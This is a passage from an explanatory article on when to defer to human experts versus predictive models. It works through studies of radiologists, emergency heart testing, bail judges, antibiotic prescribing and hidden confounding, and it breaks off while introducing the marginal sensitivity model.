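Patients rarely share exactly the same prediction and the same expert opinion, so Guo and colleagues estimate the value with two trained predictors:

1. Train one predictor of $Y$ on the model's prediction and the expert's answer, and another on the model's prediction alone.
2. For each case, treat each predictor's probability as correct and find the action with the highest expected payoff.
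3. Score both actions against the actual outcome, and subtract the payoff without the expert from the payoff with the expert.
4. Average the differences over all cases.

The expert's answer can be free text, such as a radiology report, if the predictor can process it. Guo and colleagues advise cross-validating the predictors, so that they don't just memorise the cases, and checking their calibration. They prove that remapping the chosen actions in hindsight could raise the estimate by at most $2(s_{\max}-s_{\min})$ times the calibration error of the predictor that includes the expert, where $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest payoffs.

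That bound offers limited reassurance. A predictor that ignores the expert and always returns the base rate is perfectly calibrated, yet it misses all of the expert's information. An estimate can also be too high if the predictor that lacks the expert's information is poor. When Guo and colleagues estimated the value of the same chest X-ray features with three kinds of predictor, their estimates were 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. The calibration errors were between 0.026 and 0.039, which makes the bound about as large as some of the estimates. A hospital should treat a small estimated value with caution, especially if it is close to the fee.

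### Why real teams fall short

The definition assumes a decision-maker who knows exactly how the signals relate to the outcome and always takes the best action. No person or system with the same signals can do better on average, so the true value is an upper limit on the gain from using them. The expert's full knowledge may be worth more, because $M$ may reveal only part of it.

Guo and colleagues examined how much of this potential people reach, using data from 1,088 participants who answered questions in four areas before and after receiving a classifier's advice. Depending on the area, making the best use of the advice would have lowered the mean squared error by 0.09 to 0.18 more than making the best use of the participants' first answers. The participants' actual error fell by only 0.014 to 0.058, which was no more than 37% of the estimated value in any area.

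They also ran an experiment in which 421 people guessed house prices and then revised their guesses with help from one of two models. The models were about equally accurate, but one used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them. That model's predictions had more complementary value and lowered the average percentage error by 4.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the other model.

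Even so, participants who saw only a prediction improved slightly less with the more valuable model, by 5.96 points against 6.33. (These improvements exceed the estimated values because they are measured from people's actual guesses, and the information in those guesses could have been used better.) When the screen also highlighted the features through which the model added to human judgment, participants improved more with the more valuable model, by 6.94 points against 5.31. Across all versions of the screen, the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. So the complementary value did not predict which model would help people more unless the display showed them where to use the model. A system that combines the answers itself doesn't depend on the display, but it needs past cases to learn from.

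### Blood tests and deepfakes

Guo and colleagues used chest X-rays from a teaching hospital in Boston to estimate the complementary value of radiologists' reports. The outcome was cardiac dysfunction, which they coded from two blood tests, NT-proBNP and troponin, using age-specific cut-offs. They trained five image models on 12,228 X-rays and used a rule-based tool to reduce each radiologist's written report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain". The payoff was 1 minus the squared error of the predicted probability.

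On 12,229 test images, adding any one of the five models to the reports gained at least 20% of the total available value, defined as the gain from using the reports and all five models together over using no information. The reports also added value to every model. One model, a vision transformer, added more value to the reports than any other model at every decision threshold tested, so a hospital could prefer it without first deciding how much worse one type of error is than another.

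The blood tests are a more independent standard than the votes of other radiologists, which defined the correct answer in the atelectasis study. But the comparison favours the models, because the researchers trained them to predict the test results, whereas the radiologists were describing an image. Reducing a report to three labels also loses detail. Results exist only for patients whose blood someone decided to test, a problem discussed in "Separating what experts know from their mistakes".

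The reports' added value may not come from private information, because $\operatorname{ACIV}(M;h(X))$ also includes any skill in reading the image that the expert has and the model lacks. To isolate the value of private information, we would need to measure $B(X,M)-B(X)$, where the baseline includes the whole image, using a predictor good enough to extract everything useful from that image.

Guo and colleagues also analysed data on 5,524 people who judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with a model's prediction. The model's predictions contained about 65% of the total available information value, and people's first answers contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their final answers contained only about 30%. A system that adopted those final answers would therefore have lost much of the information in the model's predictions.

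### Giving radiologists the clinical history

Most studies infer private information from experts' past decisions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, instead varied who had it. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's health system. Every radiologist saw the image and, depending on the experimental condition, also received the patient's clinical history, an AI system's predictions, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI system, CheXpert, used only the image, so the history was private to the radiologists who received it.

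Radiologists differ greatly in skill, so each took part in all four conditions. In one version of the experiment, 159 radiologists read different patients in each condition. In another, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without AI predictions and then with the predictions. The standard for a correct diagnosis was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who had both the image and the history.

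The history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' stated probabilities and this standard by 4.0%, a small but statistically significant amount. Because access to the history was randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the history caused the gain. The five experts had also read the history, so part of the gain could reflect the radiologists and experts having seen the same notes. The history was already in the hospital's files. Agarwal and colleagues explain that privacy rules and the need for manual review make such data hard to use in training, but a hospital that solved those problems could move the history from $U$ to $X$.

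The AI predictions, by contrast, did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, although CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of them. CheXpert's area under the curve, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it, was 0.85. An optimal combination of its prediction and a radiologist's opinion, formed with the patient's history but without AI, reached 0.88. So the radiologists had something to add, but they did not achieve this gain when they combined the two themselves. AI predictions helped when they confidently ruled a condition out and did harm when they were uncertain.

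Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combine their own opinion with an AI's prediction. On a log-odds scale, the correct method gives full weight to the radiologist's opinion and to whatever the AI adds beyond it. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI's prediction a weight of only 0.26. They also treated the two as independent, even though both came largely from the same image.

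Agarwal and colleagues then worked out from the AI's prediction for each X-ray who should read it: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at \$10 and estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false positive was half as bad as a missed finding. For airspace opacity, one of the two main findings they studied, the AI alone should read almost every case if a missed finding costs less than \$100. Radiologists should read at most 51% of cases no matter how high that cost is, and mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read everything, the most accurate of these policies makes fewer costly errors and saves \$4.90 per case.

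This directly supports deferral, since the best policy usually assigns a case to one decider. But that result depends on how these radiologists used the AI. If they had combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would have sent many more cases to a radiologist with AI assistance. The analysis also leaves out a fourth option, in which the radiologist gives an unaided opinion and the system combines it with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues leave that for future work because radiologists might change what they report if they knew how the system would use it. CheXpert dates from 2019, so radiologists might have less to add to a newer image model.

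### Evidence that both sides already have

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses cases where a person and an AI draw on the same evidence. It proves that, for squared error, the benefit of AI advice equals its value under best use minus a penalty for using it badly. The penalty is the average squared distance between the person's answer and the best possible answer from the same information. If the penalty exceeds the value, the advice makes the person less accurate.

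In their main model, the human and the AI each average a number of equally noisy cues about $Y$. The overlap $q$ is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. Precision, written $t$, is the inverse of the noise variance, and it grows in proportion to the number of cues. If the human treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, the mean squared error is

$$\frac1T+\frac{2q\,t_A}{T^2},\qquad T=t_0+t_H+t_A,$$

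where $t_0$ is the precision of general background knowledge, $t_H$ that of the human's cues and $t_A$ that of the AI's. The second term arises because noise in the shared cues enters the answer twice.

Suppose the human has 100 cues and the AI has 40, 30 of which the human also has, so $q=0.75$. Let the background knowledge be equivalent to another 100 cues, and set $t_0=t_H=1$ and $t_A=0.4$. The human alone has an error of 0.500. Using the AI's answer optimally would lower this by 0.008 to 0.492, but a human who counts the shared cues twice has an error of 0.521, which is 0.029 above that optimum.

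Amin and colleagues show that when $q$ is below one half, advice always helps such a person. Above one half, it helps only if $t_A$ exceeds $(t_0+t_H)(2q-1)$. In the example, the AI would need more than 100 cues for its advice to help, and with that many it would do better alone than the human does alone. The radiologists' behaviour was more complicated because they both double-counted shared evidence and gave the AI too little weight.

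Overlap also lowers an expert's value to a system, since evidence that the model already has adds little.

Two sources of evidence can be worth far more together than separately. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The AI and the doctor each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, with independent errors. A flag from either one raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but flags from both raise it to 83%. If treatment makes sense only when the chance is above 50%, neither the AI nor the doctor is worth anything alone. A router can still get the full value of combining them by sending the doctor only the people the AI flags and following the doctor's answer. If missing a case is as bad as treating a healthy person, each consultation prevents about 0.036 errors on average, so even a modest fee could outweigh the benefit.

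### When nobody knows how good a signal is

These calculations require data on both parties' answers and the outcomes. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a person who knows their own accuracy and how the AI's answers relate to theirs, but not how closely the AI's answers match the truth. They ask when this person can be guaranteed to do better with the AI than without it.

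If $H$ is the human's signal, $\delta$ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's signal and the truth, and $\gamma$ is the highest plausible covariance between the two parties' errors, the guarantee is possible only if

$$\gamma<\delta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(H\mid Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(H)}.$$

The fraction is the share of variation in the human's signal that is noise. If it is one half and $\delta$ is 0.4, then $\gamma$ must be below 0.2. The condition always holds when the errors are negatively correlated. When they are positively correlated, the AI must be more informative or the human less reliable for it to hold. The same mathematics applies with the roles exchanged, when an operator trusts a model and is considering an expert of unknown quality. If the operator knows the full joint distribution, the condition is no longer needed, and any signal that helps predict what the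 other leaves unexplained is useful, even if the errors are positively correlated. This is a strong reason to collect outcomes before deciding how to use an expert.

Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. Human and model errors were correlated at 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and at 0.216 on predictions of social-science experiments. Prompts that asked the model to think differently made the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

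The ForecastBench figure probably overstates how much evidence the two share. If an error is the forecast minus a yes-or-no outcome, two forecasters who always answer near 50% will have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they rely on unrelated evidence. The human forecasts there also had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice that of always answering 50%. Recalibration reduced the human error to 0.154, so much of the raw error came from badly scaled answers rather than missing information.

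### Humans and models with the same questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of people and GPT-5-mini on 1,886 questions about general knowledge, long documents, factual accuracy and deception. More than 420 laypeople answered the same questions as the model. The researchers did not set out to give the laypeople information that the model lacked.

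On the 952 questions in the main test, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between them by confidence scored 69.3% at best, a gain of 0.4 percentage points that the study was far too small to distinguish from chance. The model was wrong and the raters were right on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect method of choosing could have reached only about 78%. Confidence identified these questions poorly because the model was often as confident when wrong as when right.

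The potential gain was larger on the 122 test questions where the model was least confident. Combining the model's answers with those of individual raters was significantly better than either alone, but the improvement was not significant with majority votes. Showing the raters the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, but mainly on questions the model had already answered correctly.

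People without private information can therefore help where a model is weak, as the radiologists did in the atelectasis study. The overall gain was very small, as one would expect when a stronger model and weaker raters work from the same text. But the raters were laypeople, and some of them faced graduate-level science questions, so the study can't separate the effect of having no private information from that of having less skill.

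## Separating what experts know from their mistakes

ExpertTest and the deferral loss both require the outcome of every case, whatever the expert decided. Many records don't include it. A hospital finds out whether a patient had a blocked artery only if a physician orders the test, and a court finds out whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if the judge grants bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this difficulty. It does the most harm when the expert departed from the model's prediction, because that is when the outcome is most needed to see who was right.

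### Three explanations for the same record

Suppose 1,000 emergency patients have identical recorded features. Physicians test 300 of them for a blocked coronary artery and send the other 700 home untested. The test finds a blockage in 120 of the 300, so a model trained on the results will give everyone with this record a 40% risk. If the model is right, about 280 of the untested patients also had a blockage.

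But the physicians saw all 1,000 patients. The 700 untested patients may have looked healthy, and perhaps only 14 of them had a blockage. Or the physicians may have chosen whom to test more or less at random, or they may have known the 700 were at high risk but judged them too frail for the treatment that follows a positive test.

| Why physicians left 700 untested | Blockages among the 300 tested | Blockages among the 700 untested | Would testing the 700 help? |
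|---|---|---|---|
| Private information: they looked well | 120 | 14 | Hardly |
| Error: physicians chose at random | 120 | 280 | Yes |
| Different aim: too frail to treat | 120 | 280 | No |

The hospital's data are the same in all three rows. Writing $M=1$ for the decision to test, the model has learned $P(Y=1\mid X,M=1)$, whereas the rate for everyone with this record is

$$P(Y=1\mid x)=\underbrace{0.4\times0.3}_{\text{tested}}+\underbrace{P(Y=1\mid x,M=0)\times0.7}_{\text{untested}}.$$

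The data contain nothing about $P(Y=1\mid x,M=0)$, so any overall rate $P(Y=1\mid x)$ from 12% to 82% is consistent with them. Filling in the missing outcomes with the model's predictions doesn't help, because that assumes the physicians had no private information.

The same problem affects a router. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out that the usual methods of learning to defer don't directly apply, since nobody can score either the human or the model on the unlabelled cases. Every labelled patient is one the physicians tested, so among these patients the physicians look the same as a rule that tests everyone. The training data therefore doesn't show any skill they had in choosing whom not to test.

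### Heart-attack tests that found nothing

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) went further than most studies in separating the three explanations. It covered 246,265 emergency visits to a highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Physicians ordered a test for blocked coronary arteries in 2.9% of visits, either a stress test, which checks the heart under exertion, or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist puts an instrument into the arteries and examines them by X-ray. Of the tested patients, 14.6% then received a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result.

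Their risk model combined decision trees with a regularised linear regression. It used 16,405 variables available at the start of the visit, including two years of diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs, and the main symptom noted at triage. They trained it mainly on the results of tested patients, so its predictions had the weakness described above. They therefore used it only to pick out groups of patients whose physicians might have erred, and then looked at what happened to those patients, so a poor model could lead them to miss errors but not to find errors that hadn't occurred.

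Over-testing is easier to detect than under-testing because every tested patient has a result. In the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, only 1.1% of tests were positive, at a cost of about \$1.35 million per year of life saved. If physicians had ordered these tests because they saw signs of risk that the model couldn't, more of the tests would have been positive. Private information about risk therefore doesn't justify testing this group. Physicians may still have had another aim, since a hospital that earns money from each test has a reason to order too many. At a threshold of \$150,000 per life-year, 62% of all tests were not worth their cost.

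### Patients who never got the test

Physicians tested only 38.3% of the patients whose predicted risk was as high as that of the top fifth of tested patients. If the model's predictions were right, testing the rest of these high-risk patients would have found 2,738 blockages in the held-out data, compared with the 266 that physicians had found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider the larger figure implausible, and they identified part of the reason. For some patients, physicians had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, that the model was not given. Adding the ECG lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients, including all of the highest-risk untested ones. The physicians therefore had information the model lacked, and it often indicated lower risk.

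To see whether it was reassuring enough, the researchers counted adverse events in the 30 days after the visit: a later diagnosis of blockage with heart damage, a dangerous heart rhythm, or death. In the invented example, if half of all missed blockages led to such an event, 1% of untested patients would have one under the first explanation and 20% under the other two. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk is above 2%.

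Among all eligible untested patients at the hospital, 1.1% had an adverse event, so physicians were right not to test most people. But 0.9% of untested patients were in the two highest of ten risk groups, and their rate was 8.26%. The true rate may have been higher because, apart from deaths, the researchers could count only events treated in the same health system.

This step rules out private information about risk for the group as a whole, but not for each patient in it. A rate of 8.26% could also arise if physicians had correctly recognised three-quarters of these patients as having no risk and overlooked a 33% risk in the rest. A system that tested all of them would then override the physicians' correct judgments as well as their mistakes.

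Adverse events also don't show whether a patient was too frail for an invasive procedure. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had already excluded patients aged 80 or over, those with a poor prognosis, and untested patients with signs of heart damage, but a physician might see other reasons to avoid such a procedure. They therefore looked at two cheap tests, the ECG and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A physician who suspects a blockage will order these even for a patient too frail for a stent, because the results guide medication and monitoring. If a patient got neither test, the physician probably didn't suspect a blockage.

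The researchers looked at ECGs and troponin tests separately for patients in the top quarter of the predicted risk range. Of these patients, 19.1% had neither a test for blockage nor an ECG, and 4.3% of that group had an adverse event. Among those with neither a test for blockage nor a troponin result, 6.6% had an adverse event. Both rates are well above 2%, so "the physician knew but thought treatment unsuitable" is a poor explanation for these patients.

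For the untested patients who did get an ECG, it is still fair to suppose that some physicians recognised the danger and had good reasons to go no further. The event rate among all untested patients in this risk range was 7.5%, so those who got an ECG must have had events even more often than those who didn't.

### Shifts that test more

The most direct evidence comes from the timing of visits. Some triage shifts send more patients for testing than others, and which shift a patient gets is largely luck after accounting for the year, week, day and hour. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts should therefore be similar, even in ways nobody recorded. If physicians on low-testing shifts skipped testing only for patients who wouldn't benefit, the extra testing on high-testing shifts would do no good.

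On average, more testing brought no benefit. But for patients in the top fifth of predicted risk, mortality over the following year was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a fall of roughly a third. This is evidence against both private information and frailty as explanations for leaving such patients untested, because those who were tested on one shift but would not have been on another seem to have benefited.

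The direction of this result deserves more trust than its size. In a separate analysis that grouped shifts into quarters by testing rate, physicians tested 5.8% of the highest-risk patients in the lowest quarter and 32.3% in the highest. A rough comparison with those figures implies that the estimate amounts to one death prevented for about every ten extra patients tested, which is a lot for a test that leads to treatment in fewer than half of such patients. The standard error is also nearly half as large as the estimate. Physicians on shifts that test more may also be more alert to heart trouble in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer respond that better care in general should have helped low-risk patients too. But closer attention to heart trouble might not have helped those patients.

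The comparison also covers only patients whose testing depended on the shift. Even the highest-testing shifts left about two-thirds of the highest-risk patients untested, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer say they can draw no conclusion about patients whom no shift would test. Private information may fully explain why doctors don't test those patients. The researchers therefore estimate under-testing by assuming that testing rises only to the rate on the highest-testing shifts. Their lower estimate, 15.6% of the number of patients currently tested, counts only patients in the top fifth of predicted risk, where extra testing significantly reduced mortality. Their higher estimate, 99.5%, counts every risk group in which testing would be cost-effective if untested patients were like tested ones.

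The physicians' errors also followed a pattern. The linear model that best predicted their testing decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. The extra risk information in the larger model predicted who had a blockage, but not whom physicians tested. At the same predicted risk, patients who came in with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested. Physicians apparently relied on too few facts and gave too much weight to chest pain, the textbook symptom. All those facts were in $X$, so a model can help with this kind of error without any information from the bedside.

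### Judges who differ in leniency

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences between decision-makers in a similar way. New York City assigns bail cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release more defendants than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. An algorithm picks the ten with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 90, and those ten are counted as jailed. The outcomes for the remaining 80 are known because the lenient judge released them. If fewer of them failed to appear in court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose which additional ten to jail better than the strict judge did.

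This comparison doesn't require a guess about the defendants whom the lenient judge jailed. But the algorithm starts from that judge's choices, which may reflect private information from the courtroom. If lenient judges are better at predicting risk, the comparison attributes their skill to the algorithm. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2020) points out that the framework assumes all judges predict risk equally well and differ only in leniency. As with the hospital shifts, the comparison gives no information about defendants whom every judge would jail.

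Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions and concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. What a judge notices in the courtroom is outside $X$, but it can still be worthless or misleading.

### Antibiotics prescribed before the result arrives

Ribers and Ullrich avoided selective labels by studying antibiotic prescribing for suspected urinary tract infections in Denmark. General practitioners there may send a urine sample to a hospital laboratory, which reports the result whether or not they prescribe. The result nearly always takes two days or more, so they have to decide on antibiotics without it. The main analysis covers 42,480 samples from 194 clinics. An algorithm predicted the results from 1,215 variables in national registers, including the medical histories of the patient's household.

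The researchers then modelled each doctor as having two sources of information. The algorithm's prediction fixes the patient's type $\tau$. The patient's actual condition is $\nu\sim\mathcal N(\tau,1)$, with a bacterial infection if $\nu>0$. The doctor sees neither directly, but receives

$$\xi\sim\mathcal N(\tau,\sigma_\xi^2)\quad\text{and}\quad \eta\sim\mathcal N(\nu,\sigma_\eta^2).$$

The signal $\xi$ stands for what the doctor gets from the patient's background and history, and $\eta$ for what the doctor learns in the clinic from symptoms, a dipstick or a microscope. A large $\sigma_\xi$ means that the doctor makes little use of the record, and a large $\sigma_\eta$ means that the doctor learns little from the examination. A third parameter, which represents the doctor's aims, is the social cost of one prescription, through antibiotic resistance, as a fraction of the cost of leaving an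 infection untreated until the result arrives. The doctor prescribes when the chance of infection exceeds this fraction.

Roughly speaking, a doctor who prescribes more often to infected than to uninfected patients with the same predicted risk must be using clinical information. A doctor who prescribes more often to patients with higher predicted risk but the same test result is using the record. The doctor's general readiness to prescribe then determines the third parameter.

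On average, doctors relied more on what they learned in the clinic than on the patient's type, and over a third did not use patient type at all. This is close to the ideal case for combining human and model, because each has what the other lacks. The average doctor treated the harm of a prescription as 0.56 times that of an untreated infection, though this varied considerably between clinics.

Ribers and Ullrich used these estimates to simulate two policies, and calculated a third directly from the data.

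| Policy | All prescriptions | Prescriptions without a bacterial infection | Infections treated before the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show doctors the prediction | −25.4% | −44.4% | −13.2% |
| Make doctors more reluctant to prescribe | about −25% | −33.4% | −20.0% |
| Move prescriptions from low-risk to high-risk patients | −10.0% | −25.2% | no change |

Redistribution overrides the doctor where the prediction is most decisive, and it helps regardless of how one weighs resistance against illness. Showing doctors the prediction avoids 2,513 more prescriptions than redistribution does, but leaves 1,315 more infections untreated at first. Showing the prediction is the better policy if the harm from a prescription is more than $1315/2513=0.52$ of the harm from an untreated infection. The average doctor weighs a prescription at 0.56 of an untreated infection, only just above this threshold.

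The simulation also assumes that doctors would combine the prediction with their own findings correctly. The radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied fell far short of this, so the real gain from showing predictions would probably be smaller. Because the model gives each clinic a single weight for all its patients, a doctor's special caution with frail patients could appear as a difference in information. The results apply only to patients whose doctor sent a sample. Doctors are supposed to do this when the quick tests are inconclusive, so these may be the patients they know least about.

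### Replacing whole doctors

Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, ask which doctors an algorithm should replace on all their cases. Their data come from free check-ups for Chinese couples planning a pregnancy, where doctors flagged those at risk of an abnormal birth. They compare 584 doctors, who each made more than 300 diagnoses, with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees.

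Each doctor has a true positive rate (the share of abnormal births the doctor flagged) and a false positive rate (the share of normal births the doctor flagged). The algorithm has its own pair of rates at each cut-off, and these pairs form a curve. If a doctor's pair lies below the curve, some cut-off would catch more abnormal births with fewer false alarms.

Feng and colleagues make this comparison one doctor at a time, because averaging doctors with different aims can wrongly make them look worse than the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm's true positive rate is the square root of its false positive rate. A cautious doctor with a false positive rate of 0.64 and a true positive rate of 0.80 matches the algorithm, as does a doctor with rates of 0.04 and 0.20. Their average rates are 0.34 and 0.50, but the algorithm reaches a true positive rate of 0.58 at a false positive rate of 0.34.

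They allow the cut-off to differ between doctors, but assume that each doctor applies the same cut-off to every patient. Without this assumption, the comparison can be badly wrong. They construct a decision-maker who knows every risk exactly, with risks spread evenly from 0 to 1, but whose cut-off rises so steeply with risk that this person flags exactly the cases with risk below one half. The decision-maker therefore catches a quarter of the positives and flags three-quarters of the negatives, which is much worse than guessing. Cut-offs can also rise with risk in banking, though less steeply, because a lender may accept a risky borrower who pays more interest.

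If the assumption holds, a doctor who correctly uses everything the algorithm uses will lie on or above the curve, with or without private information. A doctor below it is misusing information but may still know something valuable, as Feng and colleagues' simulation illustrates. All 2,000 of its doctors observe a feature that the algorithm lacks, and 1,250 of them interpret one of the recorded features in the wrong direction. Overall, these doctors' decisions are almost unrelated to the outcome, so the test would tend to replace them. Among patients with identical records, though, the same decisions are strongly informative. Replacing them removes the misreading but also discards the private information. A system that combined them with the algorithm's prediction could correct the misreading and keep the private information.

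The Bayesian version of the test accounts for small samples by letting the algorithm replace a doctor only if some single point on its curve has at least a 95% probability of being better on both true and false positive rates. It replaced 269 of the 584 doctors. On held-out cases, the algorithm and remaining doctors together had a true positive rate of 0.332 and a false positive rate of 0.186, compared with 0.226 and 0.207 for the doctors alone.

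The analysis did not show that the other 315 doctors were better than the algorithm. When the researchers instead kept only doctors who were very probably above the curve, seven remained. For about 300 doctors, then, the result depends on whether the doctor or the algorithm is chosen when the evidence is inconclusive. A doctor with many patients is also more likely to be replaced than an equally poor one with few.

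Selective labels may matter here too. The data include only couples who had a pregnancy outcome. A couple who postponed a pregnancy after a doctor's warning would be missing, and if a couple got treatment after a warning and then had a healthy baby, the warning would count as a false alarm.

### When the record predicts the expert's decision

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova studied cases that experts find easy. If call workers at a child-welfare hotline always screen out a certain kind of report, those reports have no recorded outcomes, and a model trained on investigated families can only extrapolate to them. Reweighting the labelled cases can't help, because none of them are of that kind. But the workers' agreement may be informative. The researchers proposed training a second model to predict the workers' decisions, which are recorded for every report. When this model predicts less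 than a 5% chance of an investigation, the main model learns from the workers' decision as though it were the outcome.

Adding these labels changed little in data from Allegheny County, because the second model was confident about few of the screened-out calls. The researchers used only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. In a version of the data with partly artificial labels, the ordinary model overestimated the risk for many families who had been confidently and correctly screened out, and the added labels corrected this.

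De-Arteaga and colleagues later extended the method to decisions of both kinds. They also added a check that agreement among experts doesn't just reflect one person's habits, by estimating how much each prediction would change if a given expert's past decisions counted slightly more. They argue that if $X$ predicts a decision almost perfectly, the decision can't depend on private information outside $X$.

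Physicians who almost always make the same decision for similar patients may still know something important about the exceptions. Suppose they send home 960 of 1,000 patients with similar records and keep 40 because of something they noticed, and all 40 turn out to need admission. A model of the physicians' decisions gives each patient a 4% chance of admission, so the group counts as consistent under a 5% threshold. A system that copied the usual decision would miss all 40. If a missed patient is 25 times as bad as a needless admission, that is worse than admitting all 1,000. Private information can change at most one decision in 20 in a group that meets the threshold, but those decisions may be the broken-leg cases Meehl described.

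Experts may also know more than their decisions reveal. Physicians admitted everyone in the highest-risk subset of bleeding patients, for example, so their decisions there don't show whether they could tell those patients apart. $X$ may also predict a decision only because it predicts $U$. If everyone with a certain diagnosis code also looks ill, physicians may be reacting to how the patients look. The code will then predict their decisions until the hospital starts using it for healthier people.

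Experts can also be consistent in their mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated emergency triage with 20 experts. When the experts were reliable on some patients and poor on others, learning from their agreement raised the area under the curve from 0.80 to 0.86. When all 20 screened out every woman, the model learned their prejudice and the area fell to 0.60, even though these experts would have passed any consistency check.

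It is also unsafe to infer private information from decisions that can't be predicted from $X$, because they may equally reflect noise, differences between experts or a poor model of the experts.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a system that defers to the expert exactly where the experts are consistent. This makes sense as a way to respect the experts' aims, for example where call workers reliably send help to families whose children the authorities will never remove. It is backwards as a way to use private information, because a model could reproduce the expert's decision at least 95% of the time where the experts are consistent.

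### Routing when expert and model disagree

A router that defers whenever the expert is likely to disagree with the model would handle the 700 untested patients correctly if they had looked well to the physicians. If the physicians had instead chosen at random whom to test, it would be better to automate those cases. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't justify either deferring or automating.

A small amount of new data can resolve more than a large archive of past cases. If the hospital tested 50 of the 700 patients at random, it would expect to find one blockage if the physicians had private information about risk, and 20 if they didn't. If the true rate were 2%, fewer than one in 200 random samples of this size would contain five or more blockages. Even if it found 20, the hospital wouldn't know whether the physicians had overlooked the risk or thought the patients too frail, so it would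 also have to ask them to record why they decided against a test.

Where random testing is too invasive, the system can start by prompting the physician to order an ECG for a patient who has high predicted risk and hasn't had one. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's results suggest that the physician may not have considered a heart problem in such a patient. An ECG costs little, and the physician still decides whether to catheterise. If the physician has already seen an ECG and decided against further tests, the case for overriding that decision is much weaker, even if the model's prediction is the same.

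## Deferral rules that allow for hidden information

Unlike a prediction, a physician's prescription changes what happens to the patient. A system that learns from past prescriptions must therefore estimate how patients would have fared under treatments they didn't receive, and these estimates can be badly wrong if physicians chose treatments using information the system lacks.

Each patient has two potential outcomes: $Y(1)$ with the treatment and $Y(0)$ without it. The expert's decision $M$ is now the treatment itself, with $M=1$ for patients who receive it. The record shows only $Y=Y(M)$, the outcome under the treatment that the expert chose. (With selective labels, some cases have no recorded outcome. Here every case has one, but nobody ever sees the other.)

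The data are enough to estimate the propensity $e(x)=P(M=1\mid X=x)$, the share of patients with record $x$ whom the experts treat. The true propensity $e(x,u)$ also depends on the experts' private information $U$, so estimating it requires $U$. A hidden confounder is private information that influenced both the expert's choice and the outcome. If physicians give a drug mainly to patients who look robust, the treated patients will do well partly because they were robust, and a model fitted only to the records will overestimate the drug's benefit.

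### A treatment that looks better than it is

Gao and Yin illustrate the problem with patients who all have the same record. Outcomes are risk scores, so lower is better. Half the patients have a hidden characteristic, $U=1$, that makes the treatment work well for them. The others do better without it. Physicians notice $U$, though they don't always act on it. For 100 patients, the numbers are:

| Hidden fact | Patients | Score if treated | Score if untreated | Physicians treat |
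|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U=1$ | 50 | −2 | 0 | 40 |
| $U=0$ | 50 | 0 | −1 | 10 |

Of the 50 treated patients, 40 score −2 and 10 score 0, for an average of −1.6. Of the 50 untreated patients, 40 score −1 and 10 score 0, for an average of −0.8. The physicians' overall average is −1.2. A model that applies the treated patients' average to everyone will predict −1.6 for treating all patients, which is better than the physicians' result. Treating everyone would actually give −1.0, because half of all patients gain nothing from the treatment.

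In general, the physicians treat a share $0.5+\gamma$ of the patients with $U=1$ and $0.5-\gamma$ of the others, and the table has $\gamma=0.3$. The treated patients then average $-1-2\gamma$, the untreated ones $-0.5-\gamma$, and the physicians overall $-0.75-1.5\gamma$. (Gao and Yin give the untreated average as $-0.5+\gamma$, or −0.2 here. That must be a slip, since the two groups together would then average −0.9 instead of −1.2.)

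The same hidden fact makes the model too optimistic about treatment and makes the physicians worth consulting. A larger $\gamma$ strengthens both effects.

### Limiting how much the hidden fact can matter

Without some assumption about $U$, the records are compatible with almost anything. The usual assumption is the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. It states that private information changes the odds of treatment by at most a factor $\Lambda\ge1$:

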